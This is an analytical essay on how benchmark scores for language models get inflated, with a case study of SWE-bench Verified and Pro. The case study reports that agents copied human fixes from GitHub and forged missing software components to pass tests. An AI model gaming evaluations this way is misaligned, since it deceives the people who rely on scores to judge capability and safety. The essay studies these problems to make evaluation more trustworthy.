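Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect of unequal practice. Their term "training on the test task" covers any use of knowledge about the test's tasks during training, such as adding question-and-answer examples to the pre-training data. They don't regard it as malpractice. Most of it is targeted optimisation, but the term also covers choosing training data by benchmark results, which is closer to adaptive overfitting.

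They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where *A* is accuracy, *C* the computing power used in pre-training, $c_e$ the point (on the log scale) at which models start to beat guessing, α the rate of improvement after that, and *r* the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average gap between them at equal computing power.

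The researchers then trained every model on the same data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 maths problems, and measured the gap again.

| Test | Gap before equal practice | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

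None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. Scores still rose with computing power after the practice, so the practice hadn't simply raised every model to the maximum score.

Memorised answers are a poor explanation for the original gaps between newer and older models, because the older models caught up after training on other questions. The gap on MMLU also nearly vanished under cloze scoring, where the model is never shown the options together. The newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions and didn't necessarily have more knowledge.

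Unequal practice also changed which family of models looked best. On raw scores, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Meta's Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After equal practice, all three families got similar scores for the same computing power.

The newer models' original 19-point lead on GSM8K was still real. Training on 600,000 maths problems presumably teaches a model some mathematics, and anyone who used the models as released got the benefit. But the experiment undermines the claim that the newer models' developers had found a better way to turn computing power into ability. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and it is unclear how much current models differ in this kind of training.

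### Equal practice as a remedy

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect or prevent this kind of training, so they propose giving every model the same training before the test. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage there, and the organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it.

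Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and checked whether the benchmarks then agreed about the order. Their measure was Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs of models}}$$

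The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before the practice and 88% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any reasonable test will rank the largest above the smallest. These easy comparisons were also included before the practice, so the improvement is real, but the average of 0.76 overstates how well benchmarks agree about closely matched models.

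Giving every model the same training before the test also leaves some gaming in place. A model that has memorised the test answers keeps that advantage however much the other models are trained. The method also ranks models by what the researchers call potential, which is how good a model becomes after adaptation. This ranking is useful to a company that will fine-tune a model on its own data, but less useful to one that will use the model as sold. LM-Harmony's *train-before-test* leaderboard is meant for the first kind of company.

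Fine-tuning is difficult in practice mainly because many commercial providers don't readily allow it and many newer benchmarks have no training questions. Heckel's *Test-Time RL Alignment Exposes Task Familiarity Artifacts in LLM Benchmarks* describes a method that needs less data and begins with reinforcement learning on a single example. Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, leaves the model unchanged and trains only ten vectors that go in front of each question, which takes about a minute and a half for a 7-billion-parameter model. Neither method works on a model that outsiders can use only by sending it text.

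Equal practice might also improve developers' incentives. The 2026 paper *Leaderboard Incentives* models benchmarking as a game between developers. It proves that current benchmarks create games with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that some developer can always do better by changing its strategy. With equal practice, and under what the paper calls mild conditions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

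### How equal the inflation has to be

Anyone who trusts the order on an ordinary leaderboard is assuming that developers have fitted their models to the test about equally. The invented scores below show why this assumption matters.

| Model | Without gaming | All gain 8 points | All gain half their missing points | Unequal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 88 | 90 | 82 (+2) |
| B | 76 | 84 | 88 | 84 (+8) |
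| C | 70 | 78 | 85 | 86 (+16) |

If every model gains the same number of points, the order stays the same. It also stays the same if every model gains half the points it was missing, but A's lead over B shrinks from four points to two. On 1,000 questions, treating the two scores as independent, that lead falls from 2.2 standard errors to 1.4 and is no longer significant. With unequal gains, the order reverses completely.

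In general, the better of two models stays ahead only if its true lead is larger than the amount by which the other model's score is inflated beyond its own. Closely matched models are therefore the easiest to misrank, and they are usually the ones people most want to compare.

Some recent models have clearly had more exposure to test questions than others. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which fell from first place to last under the Anti-Hack penalty, had reproduced far more test questions than the three models compared with it. This exposure may account for its entire lead on GPQA but probably added little on OpenBookQA. The uneven drops on GSM1k suggest that exposure also varied among older models.

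The DeepSeek and Kimi models dropped by similar amounts on MaxxBench, which is consistent with equal inflation of their scores, but two models are too few to establish that equal inflation is normal. Differences in inflation of the size seen so far probably wouldn't reverse a 20-point lead, but they might reverse a two-point lead, as can a change of prompt format alone.

### Whether the order holds on other tasks

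A ranking unaffected by gaming can still be useless for choosing a model if it holds only on that benchmark. Gevers and Daelemans tested this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026) with 23 open models and four commonsense benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They compared each benchmark's ranking with the rankings on eight other tasks that should need similar reasoning, such as working out what a speaker is hinting at.

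The benchmarks predicted performance fairly well on two tasks, one about characters with false beliefs and the other about whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. On the other tasks, the results were mostly weak or inconsistent, and some correlations were negative. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places on average, which is not much better than the roughly 7.7 places expected between two random orderings of 23 models. The top three on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically had about one model in common.

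Some of this is noise, because several tasks were tiny. One had only 31 questions, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and results on three unrelated benchmarks, no correlation remained significant. But 23 models are too few for this to be strong evidence of no relationship. The study also doesn't show that gaming caused the poor predictions, since the tasks may need different abilities.

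The four original benchmarks agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of about 0.92, but predicted most of the other tasks poorly. This weakens one argument for equal practice. High agreement between benchmarks is the main evidence for equal practice, but it doesn't guarantee that their shared ranking will hold in real use. Cleaned-up versions of the four benchmarks predicted the other tasks no better overall.

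### Which decisions need a level

Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, says a benchmark can be "a bad thermometer and a good compass". Research teams can use a benchmark to see whether a change is an improvement without knowing exactly how good the model is, but certifying that a model is ready for use requires an accurate score.

| Decision | What it needs from the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Which design or training run to develop further | An order, preferably after equal practice |
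| Which of two models to use for a job | An order on that job |
| Whether a better model is worth twice the price | The size of the gap |
| Whether a model can work without supervision | A level |
| Whether a model exceeds a limit on dangerous abilities | A level |

The consequences of a mistake also differ. A research team that follows a misleading ranking wastes a round of training, as Koyejo points out, whereas a wrong certificate mostly harms users who had no say in the testing. A company can reduce that risk by first trying the model on its own work. Regulators often can't do this, and they also have to expect developers to train towards the required score.

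Inflated scores cause different harms in the last two rows of the table. If a model must score 95% to work unsupervised and gaming raises its score from 90% to 96%, people will rely on a model that fails twice as often as the standard allows. On a test of dangerous abilities, the same six points would make the model look more dangerous than it is, so the likely result is an unnecessary restriction.

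## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: the symptoms read together

Developers have quoted SWE-bench Verified scores to rank coding agents and to show how capable they are, and OpenAI tracked coding ability partly to judge the risks of its models. Researchers have looked for nearly every symptom of gaming on this benchmark, so it is a good case for following one diagnosis from start to finish.

### What the benchmark asks

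Each task starts from a real GitHub issue, which can be a bug report or a feature request. The agent gets the issue and the project's code as it stood before a human programmer resolved the issue. The agent's solution has to pass all of the hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass on the old code and catch fixes that break something else.

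The first version of SWE-bench, from 2023, had many tasks with unfair tests or vague descriptions. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three engineers on each, and the company published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference of one task. The top scores were close together, though each model still failed almost a fifth of the tasks. Either the models had stopped improving, or many of the remaining tasks were impossible to pass fairly.

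### The 138 tasks that OpenAI checked

OpenAI's audit covered the 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Those 82 alone make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had estimated earlier.

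In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes that differed from the original in some detail. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentions, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide. The human fix for one of these tasks resolved three separate issues, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. The remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

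OpenAI audited tasks that o3 often failed, so the audit was likely to find tests that are too strict. It left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, so it couldn't find lax tests among them. Lax tests seem to be common. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests, and the scores of leading agents fell by about 11 to 17 points. One agent rose from eighth place to second, and another fell from 15th to 22nd. Some of the new tests may be too strict, but the original ones clearly accepted some bad fixes.

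Maintainers can also reject a fix that passes good tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI-written fixes, and they would have rejected many that passed the tests. They also accepted only 68% of 47 human fixes that the projects had adopted, so their verdicts are noisy. The gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer limits what a score can show about usefulness, even when nobody has gamed the benchmark.

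### Scores above the apparent ceiling

If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the plateau at 81% would be saturation near that limit. But in April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Even if that model solved every other task, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82.

This is the same check as counting matches with a wrong answer key, and it has the same weakness. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some of them are passable. An agent might guess the expected function name from the project's conventions or remember it from the original fix.

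OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. It could have learned this from Django's public release notes, which a programmer who knows Django well might also remember. If recall explains all 31 passes, it added about 6 points to GPT-5.2's score.

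### What the models could recite

OpenAI looked for recall more widely by having GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained.

- GPT-5.2, given a fragment of one issue, produced the exact condition that the fix had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that another fix had changed and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
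- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of the issue and the corrected line of code.

GPT-5 had access to the reference fixes and could have leaked details of them, so a second judge checked for leaks in the strongest cases. These examples leave little doubt that all three models had seen some of the material. But OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could recite, so the probe doesn't show how much this exposure raised their scores.

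Anthropic tried to measure the effect on its own models. A Claude-based auditor compared every attempted fix with the human one and estimated the probability that the model had memorised the human fix. If any model's attempt at a task looked suspicious, Anthropic removed that task for all models. At its reference setting, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On Verified, most of the original 13.1-point lead remained.

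That is decent evidence that the newer model really is better, but it supports the ranking of the two models without confirming how high either score should be. The filter works by resemblance, so it can miss a memorised fix that the model has rewritten. Anthropic itself notes that the results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks that the filter removed.

### Two errors in opposite directions

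Strict tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two interact. A narrow test may require a function name that appears nowhere in the issue. A model that has seen the task may know that name, which would give it no advantage on a fair test. OpenAI found that models that had seen a task were more likely to pass it for this reason.

Suppose two equally good models each solve 90% of the 418 tasks without known flaws. A clean model that fails all 82 flawed tasks scores 75.2%, while a contaminated model that passes half of them scores 83.4%. Contamination inflates the second model's score by 8 points, but that score is still below the 90% that both models achieve on the tasks without known flaws. Repairing the tests would raise both scores and remove most of the contaminated model's advantage.

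### Disguised projects

Chen, Yang and colleagues looked for format sensitivity in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) by disguising each project without changing what its code does. They reworded the issue, replaced the project's own names throughout (Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite"), reordered the code within files and rewrote the part near the bug. A translator converted the agent's edits back for grading.

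| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names replaced | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points, though only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Rewording the issue barely changed scores, so an evaluator who tried only paraphrases might have concluded that the benchmark was uncontaminated.

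Chen and colleagues also ran a control that most studies of this kind lack, disguising 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of the tasks (17.27%) both before and after they were disguised. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making tasks harder to solve.

The control is a good idea, but it's too small to settle the matter. GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its score on Verified, and the same percentage loss on the fresh tasks would be only 4 points. If a tenth of the fresh tasks changed result, whether from pass to fail or from fail to pass, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way. The result is therefore evidence against an 11-point loss on the fresh tasks, but not against a 4-point one.

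An agent can also know a famous project well without having memorized the test's answers. A programmer with years of Django experience would slow down too if someone renamed everything in it. In one task, the agent reached the same fix on the original and disguised versions, but needed 37 steps on the original and 217 on the disguised one. It seems more likely that the agent lost its knowledge of where things were in the code than that it lost a memorized fix.

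### Finding the file without seeing the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* gave models only the issue, withholding other information an agent needs, and asked which file contained the bug. The models were right up to 76% of the time. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) compared two Claude models on Verified and on other collections of Python issues.

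| Result from the issue text alone | Verified | BeetleBox | Fresh tasks, January 2025 | Fresh tasks, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 named every edited file | 65% | 12% | 17% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 named at least one | 73% | 43% | 35% | 34% |

Claude 3.7's results were similar. Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the gap is three- to sixfold. But that measure is harder to meet when a fix touches several files, and fixes in the other collections apparently touch more. When Claude 3.5 named at least one file correctly, it named every file in about nine in ten cases on Verified, compared with fewer than three in ten on BeetleBox. The second row is a fairer comparison, and its gap is only about twofold. That still suggests familiarity with these projects or tasks, although Verified's issues may also mention file names more often.

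### The successor

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built from longer tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI's probe had found less recall on Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then audited Pro, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers reviewed each flagged task separately and put the number at 249 (34.1%). Most of the flaws were overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, all of which make correct work fail. Lax tests, which raise scores, were the main flaw in 4.1% of the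 benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers.

So the replacement had a larger known share of broken tasks than the benchmark it replaced, although the two audits chose their tasks differently. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models instead of adapting old issues. That would avoid many of these mismatches and keep solutions off the internet at first, but models could still be fitted to the benchmark. MaxxBench left open whether this had happened with DeepSWE, whose tasks are purpose-written.

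The audit covered faulty tasks, but on Pro, agents also looked up answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the human fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The other 114 amount to about 16 points on the full benchmark, some of which may be ordinary variation between runs.

The score with GitHub blocked is close to a true counterfactual, because the same model attempted the same tasks without the advantage. A penalty like the Anti-Hack score would have subtracted 48 points instead of 16.

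SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair by Zheng and colleagues from September 2026, supports the same conclusion. According to Dan and colleagues' summary, blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes, a net loss of about 23 percentage points if the comparison covered all 731 tasks.

Dan's team, which includes Scale AI staff, repaired 391 of the original tasks and discarded 89. Together these make up 66% of the benchmark, but that figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30% because about half of the changes fixed the grading setup rather than the task. A second engineer checked each instruction rewritten after an audit flag by solving the task from the new text alone, without having seen the original. The team also cut off internet access and graded each fix in a clean copy of the project, because some agents had forged missing software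 components and their own test machine had accepted them.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and the weakest of the 11 systems scores 87.2%. Every earlier setup had failed 18 of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, and all the leading systems now solve 15. Faulty tasks had plainly been lowering scores. The team acknowledges that the new scores don't rule out memorization, because the fixes were public before the models came out.

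### Why a lower score on the new test proves little

Anthropic's April 2026 figures show that a drop in every score on a new benchmark is weak evidence that the old scores were inflated.

| Model | Verified | Pro | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% | 26.4 |

Pro's tasks are longer, cover more languages and, as the audit later showed, are more often broken. Any of these would lower a model's score even without gaming. On the logistic scale, all three drops are about the same size (1.3 to 1.5 units), so Mythos Preview's smaller raw drop doesn't mean that Anthropic fitted it to Verified less closely. As on MaxxBench, either a harder test or equal inflation could explain the similar drops.

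The software around the model also affects scores. When Epoch AI upgraded its agent tools, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores on Verified rose significantly, though the tasks were essentially the same. Two developers' scores on two benchmarks may differ in all these ways at once.

In Chen's experiment, GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.27% on the fresh tasks, a gap of almost 30 points. Disguising the projects lowered scores by at most 11 points, so the familiarity effect measured by the format test is far smaller than this gap. Difficulty probably explains much of the rest.

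### The patterns side by side

Combinations of symptoms narrow the diagnosis, though no single symptom settles it. In the table, "excess" means more than matched fresh tasks or reference models show.

| Explanation favoured | Format drop | Novelty gap | Recall | Bunching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination that raised the score | Excess, or none if the leak came in many forms | Excess | Yes, unless later training hid it | Possible |
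| Exposure with little benefit | No excess | No excess | Yes | Possible |
| Targeted optimisation | Often similar on fresh tasks in the same style | Excess on tasks in another style | No | Possible |
| Mastery | Small | Small | No | Near 100% |
| Faulty tests | No excess | Depends on the new test | No | Below 100% until somebody repairs the tests |
| **Observed on Verified** | 6 to 14 points, with one small control | Large, but difficulty not matched | Yes, in all three models probed | Near 81%, until April 2026 |
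| **Observed on Pro** | No comparable test | No matched test | Some, weaker than on Verified | Above 95% for the best systems after repair |

SWE-bench Verified shows signs of both contamination and faulty tests. The models' recall of benchmark material is strong evidence of contamination. The drop in scores when the format changes makes some inflation likely, though none of the studies gives a reliable estimate of how much. Faulty tests better explain the plateau, because 82 flawed tasks are enough to hold uncontaminated models near 84%. This evidence doesn't suggest that any developer deliberately trained on the tasks, since ordinary collections of public code contain the same fixes.

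The evidence that Pro has faulty tests is much stronger than the evidence that it is contaminated. The largest measured score inflation on either benchmark came from agents looking up answers, which none of the four symptoms is meant to detect. Lookup can also be mistaken for recall, because a fix copied from GitHub looks the same in the final submission as one reproduced from memory. Telling them apart requires a record of what the agent did or a rerun without internet access.

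### Publishing an audit trail

Outsiders could check much of this if leaderboards published the evidence with the scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, what the maintainers did about leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also show a score for that part.

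Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the findings of both audits but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts and each model's result on each task, anyone could recalculate the Verified scores without the 82 flawed tasks and see which of the 82 each model passed. If Mythos Preview passed tasks that depend on an unguessable name, and equally strong models with earlier training cutoffs didn't, memorization would be the natural explanation. If all of them passed, the tasks were probably fairer than OpenAI thought.

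Even basic details are often missing. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that the original SWE-bench paper doesn't identify a release of the benchmark or a version of its grader. Without those details, readers can't tell whether two scores come from the same test. Epoch AI's page on Verified is closer to what Ganhotra wants. It gives version numbers, dates each change, explains why 16 tasks are missing and describes how the company prevents the agent from accessing later fixes.

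Ganhotra would hold companies' private benchmarks to the same standard. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test but didn't disclose what the test contains or who vetted it. A record of both would help, but outsiders would still have to trust the company's account, and publishing a live benchmark's hidden requirements would leak them. An outside auditor could hold the full record while the test is in use and release it once the test is retired.
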